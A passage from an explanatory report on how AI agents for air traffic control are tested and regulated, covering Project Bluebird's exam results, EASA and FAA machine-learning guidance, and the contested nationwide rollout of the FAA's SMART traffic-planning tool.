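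The team has published results for two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes and levels that keep the aircraft apart. Neither learned its decisions from data. The table shows which skills the assessor judged satisfactory, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*:

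| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The written reports helped the developers improve Hawk. In January, several aircraft left the sector at the wrong level, and one was so far off that it involved two other sectors. The developers gave exit levels more priority, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed level. The developers also made Hawk look for conflicts earlier, which improved its planning.

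The gain may partly reflect adaptation to particular exercises. The paper refers to only three exam exercises, which suggests that both rounds used the same ones, and the developers had detailed feedback from the first round. The college has 12 versions of the exam, and Keane and colleagues propose testing agents on all of them.

In an article from CANSO, the project team admits that the agents failed the first test but says that passing was not the aim. It attributes one agent's difficulties to a lack of processing power rather than its method. NATS (2026) reports that it also used BLADE, a platform based on the twin, to assess human trainee controllers in autumn 2025.

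### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

Both agents failed on safety. The assessor noted that no aircraft lost separation under either agent, but objected that the agents had not ensured separation. For Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

Controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even without further instructions. Suppose aircraft A is at flight level 300 and wants to climb to 360. Aircraft B is at level 340, and their paths cross in five minutes. If A climbs immediately at 2,000 feet per minute, it will be 2,000 feet above B when they cross. An agent that relies on this prediction would clear A to level 360. But if the pilot starts a minute late and climbs at 1,200 feet per minute, A will be only 800 feet above B, less than the required 1,000.

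A careful controller clears aircraft A only to level 330 until the two aircraft have passed, so that a late pilot, a slow climb or a radio failure does not cause a loss of separation. If the pilot happens to climb quickly, clearing A to a higher level immediately also results in zero losses of separation.

A separation count from the exam exercises could hardly reveal this difference. To match the college's simulator, the twin's trajectory model for these exercises omits the random variation it applies to real sectors. If an aircraft climbs fast in an exercise, it does so on every run, so an instruction that depends on a fast climb will work every time.

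The exam is also very short. By the rule of three, 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows only that the rate is probably below two an hour. The six failures are more informative. If one such failure in 100 led to a loss of separation in real traffic, an agent that made six every 90 minutes would cause one about every 25 hours, but would still have a 94% chance of completing the exam without one.

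The figure of one in 100 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. Failures to ensure separation are a leading indicator, like the close encounters near Washington, and testers would likewise need to show how they relate to actual danger. Counting them also takes instructors' time. The twin has an automatic measure called "technical safety", which checks whether aircraft would stay separated without further instructions, with a wide allowance for uncertainty. If this measure agreed with the instructors' judgements, testers could apply it to thousands of hours of simulated traffic.

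### An agent that tests its plans before acting

Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, propose an agent called Mallard that tries to ensure separation as part of its planning. It repeats the following steps every few seconds:

1. It plans an efficient path for each aircraft in the sector and each one due within 15 minutes.
2. It simulates the next hour in the twin, with expected conditions, with different winds and with slow pilot responses. It also checks what would happen if radio contact failed for 15 minutes.
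3. It takes the earliest conflict and tries standard solutions in order of preference, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes.
4. It simulates all the traffic again, because the solution may have created a new conflict. It can combine up to three changes before it has to go back and try another solution.
5. If it finds no safe plan, it falls back on cautious vertical separation.

Mallard is designed for airspace with fixed routes, where parallel lanes are 7 nautical miles apart. Aircraft should stay within 1 nautical mile of their lane, so two that drift towards each other from adjacent lanes are still at least 5 nautical miles apart. This separation depends on satellite navigation, and jamming could cause many aircraft to leave their lanes at once.

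So far, Mallard has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and controllers who reviewed its reasoning found it similar to their own. A harder test in the same digital twin would have a serious weakness, because any error in the twin would affect both Mallard's plan and the test of that plan. For example, if simulated aircraft descended more slowly than real ones, Mallard could choose an unsafe plan and the test would pass it. Exposing the error would require an independent simulator or recorded flights.

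### How far faster simulation helps

No instructor could watch enough exercises to support a claim about very rare accidents, so testers would have to rely on automatic measures. Demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure. At 200 times real time, this requires

3,000,000,000 / 200 = 15 million machine-hours,

or about 1,700 machine-years. The twin reaches that speed only in the simplest scenarios:

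| Simulation | Speed relative to real time | Machine-years for 3 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest scenarios | 200 | 1,700 |
| One sector | 50 | 6,800 |
| Whole London area | 10 | 34,000 |

These totals are large, but a thousand computers could complete the first in under two years. If the target is set per flight hour, a sector with ten aircraft needs only a tenth of the simulated time, because each simulated hour produces ten flight hours.

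The agent's own calculations may take much more computing time than the simulation. Suppose Mallard plans every six seconds and simulates three versions of the next hour each time. It then simulates 1,800 hours of traffic for every hour it controls. If those simulations also ran at 200 times real time, 3 billion hours of testing would take about 3 million machine-years.

Rare-event simulation and adaptive stress testing could greatly reduce the amount of simulation needed. The digital twin can reproduce its generated scenarios from random seeds, and Lee and colleagues also used random seeds to control the ACAS X simulator. But even three billion hours of traffic drawn from ordinary flights would contain no cabin decompression unless somebody added one.

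### Whether the exam predicts behaviour in an emergency

Human trainees who pass the basic course go on to more advanced training, so passing it would not qualify an agent to handle real traffic either.

The exam also relies on certain abilities going together, as they usually do in people. A trainee who can separate aircraft in an exercise probably also understands what a pilot who reports smoke in the cabin needs, but there is no reason to expect this of software. Hawk could pass every exercise without having a rule for an aircraft that cannot hold its altitude. Falcon might find no plan that satisfies all its constraints if an aircraft descended through several occupied levels. In one of the January exercises, an aircraft was too high to reach its exit level, and the assessor noted that Hawk had not tried to make it circle to lose height.

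The machine version of the exam also leaves out much of the work that goes wrong in real incidents. Agents send instructions through a software interface, can instruct several aircraft at once, and do not have to check that pilots repeat instructions correctly. They do not verify the altitude reports of arriving aircraft or resolve conflicts by talking to neighbouring sectors. The exam does not cover problems such as misheard flight levels, the failed telephone calls before the Überlingen collision, or the blocked radio message in Washington.

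Testers can examine software much more thoroughly than they can examine a person. They can give an agent the same emergency a thousand times with small variations, and they can read the rules of an agent like Hawk. But copies of an agent are identical, unlike human controllers. If one agent controlled ten sectors, an event it mishandled could cause a common-mode failure in all of them.

A better test would hold back whole types of emergency as well as individual exercises. For example, developers could prepare an agent for radio failures and intruding aircraft, and examiners could then test it on a cabin decompression. Success with several unfamiliar types would be some evidence that the agent could handle other unfamiliar types, although examiners could still only test the types they thought of.

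Keane and colleagues suggest that the twin could warn an agent when traffic moves outside the conditions in which its predictions are reliable, and that the agent could then give up control. This would help only if a human had enough time to understand the situation and take over.

Agents that learn from experience are harder to examine because their developers cannot simply read the rules the agents follow. Project Bluebird has trained one such agent by reinforcement learning, but the published exam grades do not include it. In stress tests by Guo and colleagues, even random hostile aircraft caused many conflicts for a learned separation system, which is a reason to test such agents well beyond the exam.

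### The planned shadow trial

The project's next major test was to be a shadow trial in 2026, according to Karp and Iannotta in *Aerospace America*. An agent would receive live traffic data through a one-way link and give instructions to digital copies of the aircraft in the twin. Researchers would then compare its performance with that of the human controllers at Swanwick. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the London Middle sector while human controllers handled the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but the article gives no figures.

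In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still listed the live trial as an aim, though the project had recently gained access to live data. No result appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the trial has taken place. The CANSO article mentions a "live trial", but this appears to mean the first exam.

A shadow trial would expose an agent to real traffic and weather, including irregularities that nobody thought to simulate. But real pilots follow the human controller's instructions, so if the agent turns an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, the twin has to simulate everything the aircraft does afterwards. The trial would be more informative if researchers recorded every time the agent and the controller chose differently, and asked other controllers to judge both choices without knowing which was the agent's.

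## Machine learning rules in Europe and the United States, and the launch of SMART

The agents in Project Bluebird have instructed only simulated aircraft, and regulators are still working out what evidence to require before such software handles real ones. Machine learning already has a more limited role in daily traffic management. On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using SMART around Washington to recommend changes to routes and departure times. It extended the tool nationwide seven weeks later.

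### What EASA asks of a machine learning system

EASA's March 2024 concept paper, which defines edge and corner cases, classifies systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 software assists a human, level 2 software works with a human as a team, and level 3 software acts much more independently. The paper gives guidance for levels 1 and 2.

With ordinary software, engineers write down what the program should do and test it against each requirement. Nobody writes the rules of a trained model, because it derives them from examples. EASA therefore sets requirements for the examples as well. In simplified form, a developer has to:

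1. define the operational design domain, with a range and a distribution for each parameter;
2. show that the data are complete (they cover the whole domain) and representative (they occur in roughly the proportions expected in service);
3. test the trained model on separate data, including edge cases, corner cases and other adverse conditions, and estimate how much worse it may perform on new data;
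4. make the system monitor its inputs and outputs, and warn the user when it leaves the conditions for which its performance was shown;
5. record data in service and compare the results with the safety targets.

In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this guidance into formal specifications. Its notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, covers levels 1 and 2 and is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples. This first proposal would not cover an agent trained by reinforcement learning, such as one of those in Project Bluebird.

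### An arrival-time predictor in an unusual storm

Suppose a model predicts when each aircraft will land at a large airport, and traffic managers use its predictions to decide how many flights to hold on the ground at other airports. Its training data cover 500,000 arrivals over two years. One afternoon, thunderstorms close two of the four arrival routes while a very strong headwind slows traffic.

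Both conditions are within the operational design domain. The headwind occurs for 1% of arrivals and the closures for 0.5%. If they were independent, both would apply to 0.005% of arrivals, or 25 in the data. But all 25 may have landed on the same afternoon, in which case the data include only one such storm. To show that the data are complete, a developer should therefore count storms instead of flights.

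The test data have the same problem. If the developer assigns flights to training and testing at random, some of the 25 go into each set, and the model is tested on a storm that was also in its training data. Reserving whole storms for testing avoids this.

Average accuracy would not reveal a weakness either. If the model is normally wrong by two minutes but by 15 minutes in this kind of storm, the storm flights raise its average error by only

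13 minutes × 0.00005 ≈ 0.04 seconds.

The limit that EASA wants on performance with new data is useful but does not cover the storm. Suppose the model is wrong by more than five minutes for 2% of 10,000 independent test flights. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives 95% confidence that the true share is below

2% + √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 3.2%.

This holds only if new flights come from the same distribution as the test flights. Flights on the afternoon of the storm do not, so the model could be wrong for every one of them.

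To test the corner case directly, the developer can simulate a recorded storm over different arrival routes, at busier hours and with stronger winds. Aircraft would then make detours that nobody has recorded, so the result depends on how well the simulation represents pilots and controllers in bad weather.

### Detecting inputs outside the domain

The simplest monitor checks whether each input is within its permitted range. It would miss this storm because every value is allowed. A better monitor also checks whether the values normally occur together.

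Take two inputs, the number of aircraft due in the next hour and the number that landed in the last hour. Let z₁ and z₂ be their distances from their averages, in standard deviations. The two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of ρ = 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the pair is, is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

On a busy day, both inputs may be two standard deviations above average, which gives d² = 4.2. In the storm, demand is two standard deviations above average and landings are two below, so d² = 80. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, one ordinary flight in 1,000 has a d² above 13.8. A monitor with that threshold would flag the storm but not the busy day.

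It would also produce about 500 false alarms in two years, compared with at most 25 correct ones. A traffic manager who saw a false alarm every day or two might soon stop paying attention. But storm alarms arrive close together, so the monitor could wait for several within a few minutes before warning anyone.

An input monitor cannot detect a change in something it does not measure. Suppose hail damages the runway lights and controllers double the spacing between landings. The inputs look normal at first, but the predictions are wrong. EASA calls this novelty, and the system can detect it only from its prediction errors. If those errors normally have a standard deviation of two minutes and ten aircraft in a row land an average of four minutes later than predicted, chance is unlikely to explain the delay. By then, traffic managers have already released more flights towards the airport.

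A warning also has to trigger a response. The system could widen the stated uncertainty of its predictions, switch to a simpler calculation based on distance and speed, or tell the traffic managers to stop relying on it. The last option works only if the managers still know how to plan the arrivals without the system.

### The FAA roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It sets out principles and planned work, but describes what a developer must show in far less detail than EASA's paper does. It recommends starting with low-risk uses, learning from experience and relying on industry standards where possible. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with people.

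The roadmap's most useful distinction is between "learned" and "learning" AI. A learned system stays fixed after training, so engineers can test one version and approve it before it enters service. A learning system keeps changing in use, so earlier test results may not apply to the current version, and the FAA would need some form of continuous assurance for it. The arrival-time predictor is a learned system, but if its developer retrained it every month, each new version would need at least some of the tests again.

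Both regulators have looked to a joint standard for developing machine learning systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are writing it for equipment on aircraft and on the ground. The first edition concentrates on supervised models that do not change in service. Its publication has been delayed several times.

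| Document | Type | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Second issue published in March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Consultation closed in February 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Principles and plans | First version published in 2024 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard | In draft, final publication unconfirmed |

None of these documents is binding in itself. A standard gains legal weight only when a regulator accepts it as a way to comply with a rule.

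### What SMART does

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories. In June 2026, the FAA chose the company Air Space Intelligence to build it. The 12-year contract, worth nearly $876 million, also covers a larger platform called Flow Management Data and Services. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, SMART runs within that platform, which will replace the FAA's ageing traffic flow system.

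SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity, then recommends different routes or departure times. For instance, if storms are likely to block a busy route in three hours, SMART might suggest rerouting some flights before they leave the gate. In *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, Davis describes it as predictive machine learning, not generative AI. One concern the lawmakers raised in their letters was that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. That concern applies less to a predictive model, although such a model can still be badly wrong.

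The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes SMART as a planning layer that leaves the separation of aircraft to controllers. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the tool serves traffic managers, who decide whether to accept each recommendation. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI".

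SMART would probably count as level 1 on EASA's scale. It is also much less critical than ACAS X. If it recommends a poor route, the most likely result is delay. Controllers still watch the aircraft and TCAS still provides a last defence, so nobody needs to show that SMART makes fewer than one error in a billion hours.

But traffic planning also has a safety purpose, because it keeps the number of aircraft in each sector within what controllers can handle. Even though SMART gives no instructions to aircraft, it could weaken controllers' ability to separate them if it sent too many flights into one sector. An assessment of SMART should therefore cover overloaded sectors as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

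### The dispute over the launch

On the day SMART began, Don Beyer, the congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend it. He said the agency was using his constituents as "guinea pigs". Common Dreams reports that he wanted the suspension to last at least until controller feedback and independently verified stress testing had shown that the tool was safe. Duffy called the criticism "complete stupidity" and said the software could predict weather and so improve decisions about flights.

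The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had not been involved in SMART's "design, testing, or implementation" and so could not judge its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The union did not call the tool unsafe or ask for its withdrawal. Its lack of involvement suggests that the developers missed an obvious source of corner cases, since controllers know which routes look free on a map but cause trouble in practice. Individual controllers may still have contributed without the union.

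Beyer later spoke with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that Beyer called it "a good conversation" and that it eased some of his worries. He still opposed the tool, however, and Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026) names him among the leaders of a letter dated 9 October that asked the FAA to pause it.

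In the letter, published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), the signatories wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that some safety workers had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages, which is close to what EASA would want to know.

### What test evidence is public

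The FAA has released very little information, and the only accuracy figure dates from May 2026, before the agency had chosen a supplier. Three companies had built digital twins of US airspace, and Bedford said all three represented how it works "at about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). He did not say what the figure measured. It does not sound like a statistical confidence level, which would need a margin of error.

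The 96% figure may mean that the models predicted traffic correctly 96% of the time. If so, and if severe storms affect 4% of hours, a model could score 96% by being wrong in every storm and right in every other hour. The figure would be more informative if the FAA reported it separately for storms, runway closures and equipment failures.

FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026) reports that the companies built their twins in a few months from more than 20 years of data. A record that long must contain many unusual storms, but routes, fleets and procedures have changed over that time, so data from older storms is less useful for predicting how today's traffic would respond.

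The other published results come from operational use. By 10 November, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures measure efficiency, and even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the rule of three would show only that the rate of problems is probably below about 1.7%. The FAA has not explained how it estimated the savings, which depend on what would have happened to each flight without the reroute.

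EASA has no authority over SMART, but its list shows what is missing:

| What EASA would ask for | Public evidence on SMART |
|---|---|
| Defined operating conditions | A plan to start at 24,000 feet and above |
| Data that cover those conditions | More than 20 years of data for the prototypes |
| Accuracy on new data | "About 96%" for three prototypes, undefined |
| Tests of edge and corner cases | None known |
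| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | None known |
| Results in service | 180 reroutes and their average savings |

In Davis's article, officials told NewsNation that the tool went through phased operational testing, staff training and assessments before it expanded beyond Washington. The FAA may therefore have much better evidence than it has published. But lawmakers had still received nothing substantive by 24 November, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*.

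A stress test of the kind Beyer requested would be practical. The FAA could replay the 100 worst storm days in its records, let SMART make recommendations and count how often a sector would have exceeded its capacity. It could then repeat the test with data streams removed, first one at a time and then in pairs. With 200 streams, there are 19,900 possible pairs, few enough for a computer to test all of them on at least some of the days. As in Project Bluebird's planned shadow trial, a simulation would have to supply the new paths of the rerouted flights.

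### A staged introduction that sped up

Introducing a tool in stages limits how many flights an undiscovered fault can affect. The stages help most when somebody decides in advance what results are needed at each one and what result would stop the tool's use from expanding.

The FAA's plan had some of these features. FLYING's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that the first deployment would concentrate on airspace at 24,000 feet and above, where traffic is simpler than near airports. According to Broderick in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*, the FAA intended to expand "as the process is validated". FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported that Duffy said "We slow roll this" at the launch and pointed to the following summer for gradual improvement.

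The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before nationwide use. It would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART to all 22 en route control centres on 10 November, after 50 days. The FAA may have had good reasons, but it has not published the criteria that the first stage had to meet. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, notes that the expansion went ahead despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight.

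Fifty days is a short time to encounter rare conditions, since an event that happens once a year on average has an 87% chance of not occurring in that time. The period from 21 September to 10 November also excludes the summer thunderstorm season and most of the winter snow. Even the full 90 days would have excluded the summer. SMART is intended largely for bad weather, but it will be used in summer storms for the first time only after it has reached every centre. The FAA could reduce the risk by treating that summer as another test stage, with a limit on how many flights SMART may move at once.

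Choosing Washington first is also debatable. Some lawmakers asked why the FAA had not begun in simpler airspace. Starting in a quiet region would have exposed fewer passengers to a fault, but the FAA would have learned less about how the tool handles dense traffic. As a compromise, the FAA could have had SMART make recommendations in both Washington and a quieter region, but followed them only in the quieter one.

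### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials blamed ageing equipment rather than SMART. The FAA said that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

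Bedford's later account supports this. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was installing a device that connects old circuits to the newer network, unaware that the main fibre optic line had a fault. The device could not configure itself, and when he forced the installation, it flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line. These findings are preliminary, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

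The failure is still relevant to staged introduction. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* reports that 68 of these devices had gone into service elsewhere without trouble. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a failure rate of more than 4% of installations. The 69th installation combined a faulty line, a copper backup and an unnecessary default setting, a corner case that had apparently not arisen at the earlier sites.

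Bedford also told Congress that a similar outage in 2009 had led to safeguards for network changes. He no longer thought those safeguards had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

The more relevant risk for SMART is a failure in the networks that supply its data. If a failure stopped only some of its 200 data streams, SMART might continue to make recommendations from incomplete data. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats asked what would keep traffic control reliable if SMART had an outage, and set a deadline of 30 November for an answer. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

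### What human review can catch

Staff at a SMART operations centre, open around the clock, check each recommendation before it goes to local facilities, which can reject it. These checks should catch many errors, such as a route through closed airspace or a departure time that has already passed. Local staff may also know things that are missing from the data streams, such as that a trainee is controlling a sector.

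Two reviews are very effective if they are independent. If one recommendation in 1,000 is harmful and each review catches 90% of the harmful ones, only one recommendation in 100,000 will be both harmful and approved. But the local staff know that specialists have already approved the recommendations they review. If this makes them less critical, and they catch only 20% of what the specialists missed, the figure rises to one in 12,500.

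Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The lawmakers' letter of 9 October cites a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it, and that it also occurs in teams. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems because the system has not pointed them out. Human review of recommendations does not protect against the second kind of error. If SMART fails to predict that a sector will be overloaded, it may make no recommendation for the reviewers to check.

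Much of this research comes from experiments with simulated tasks, and nobody has published a measurement for SMART. The early workload was probably light, since 180 reroutes in 50 days is fewer than four a day, although the total number of recommendations is unknown. A storm could quickly increase the workload. If one reviewer received 300 recommendations within four hours, they would have 48 seconds for each, enough to check that a route was legal but hardly enough to compare it with the alternatives.

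### One error in many recommendations

Reviewers examine recommendations one by one, which is a weakness when a single error affects many flights. Suppose a sector can safely handle 15 aircraft at once. The data stream that reports its expected traffic freezes at 12, and SMART recommends eight reroutes through the sector over the next half hour. Each approval looks correct because the reviewer sees 12 aircraft and room for one more, but 20 aircraft arrive, five over the safe limit.

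Reviewers and SMART rely on the same wrong number, so more careful review would not solve this problem. This is a common-mode failure of the tool and its safeguard, much like the wrong altitude that misleads both a controller and TCAS. An automatic check could catch the error by adding up the effects of all recent recommendations and comparing the total with a count from a separate source. The older traffic flow system could provide that count as long as the FAA keeps it running.

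The FAA could also measure how well human review works, for example by inserting deliberately faulty recommendations into training sessions, some during simulated storms. If reviewers caught all 50 faulty recommendations in a test, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 6% for faults of that kind. Reviewers who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual, so their miss rate in normal work could be somewhat higher.

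Records from daily use are harder to interpret. If staff accept 99% of SMART's recommendations, the recommendations may be very good, or staff may have stopped checking them. Comparing acceptance rates in quiet and busy hours would help distinguish the two, because a rate that rises with workload suggests that staff are checking less. The October letter asked whether the FAA records acceptances and overrides.

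### The FAA as operator and regulator

The FAA runs US air traffic control through its Air Traffic Organization, and it is also the national safety regulator. A separate FAA office oversees the Air Traffic Organization, but both answer to the same administrator, who has publicly promoted SMART. In the UK, NATS and its regulator, the CAA, are separate organisations.

The American arrangement has the advantage that the people who oversee SMART can get its data without negotiating with a company, and the agency can switch the tool off immediately. A separate regulator does not guarantee close scrutiny, since the CAA never audited NATS's flight plan processor before it failed. But a separate regulator can appoint an independent panel to investigate the operator in public, as the CAA did afterwards.

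It is unclear who decided that SMART was ready. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had formally decided to put it into service, whether anyone had signed a safety risk assessment, and whether officials had skipped any steps to meet the September date. They also asked whether the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent agency, had directed the launch. A White House memorandum classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact, a category that requires testing before deployment and an impact assessment with independent review. The FAA could argue that a planning tool falls outside this category, but the memorandum would then require it to put that decision in writing.

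Unproven allegations that the FAA retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout make the double role a more serious concern. If the allegations are true, staff have a reason to keep quiet about the errors that a staged introduction is supposed to reveal, as some did before the Washington collision at facilities where managers discouraged near-miss reports.

In October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART's risk assessments, performance standards and monitoring. An audit could establish what the FAA tested and whether the results justified nationwide use. But the auditors can only make recommendations, so the FAA decides whether to suspend SMART unless Congress or the Department of Transportation intervenes.
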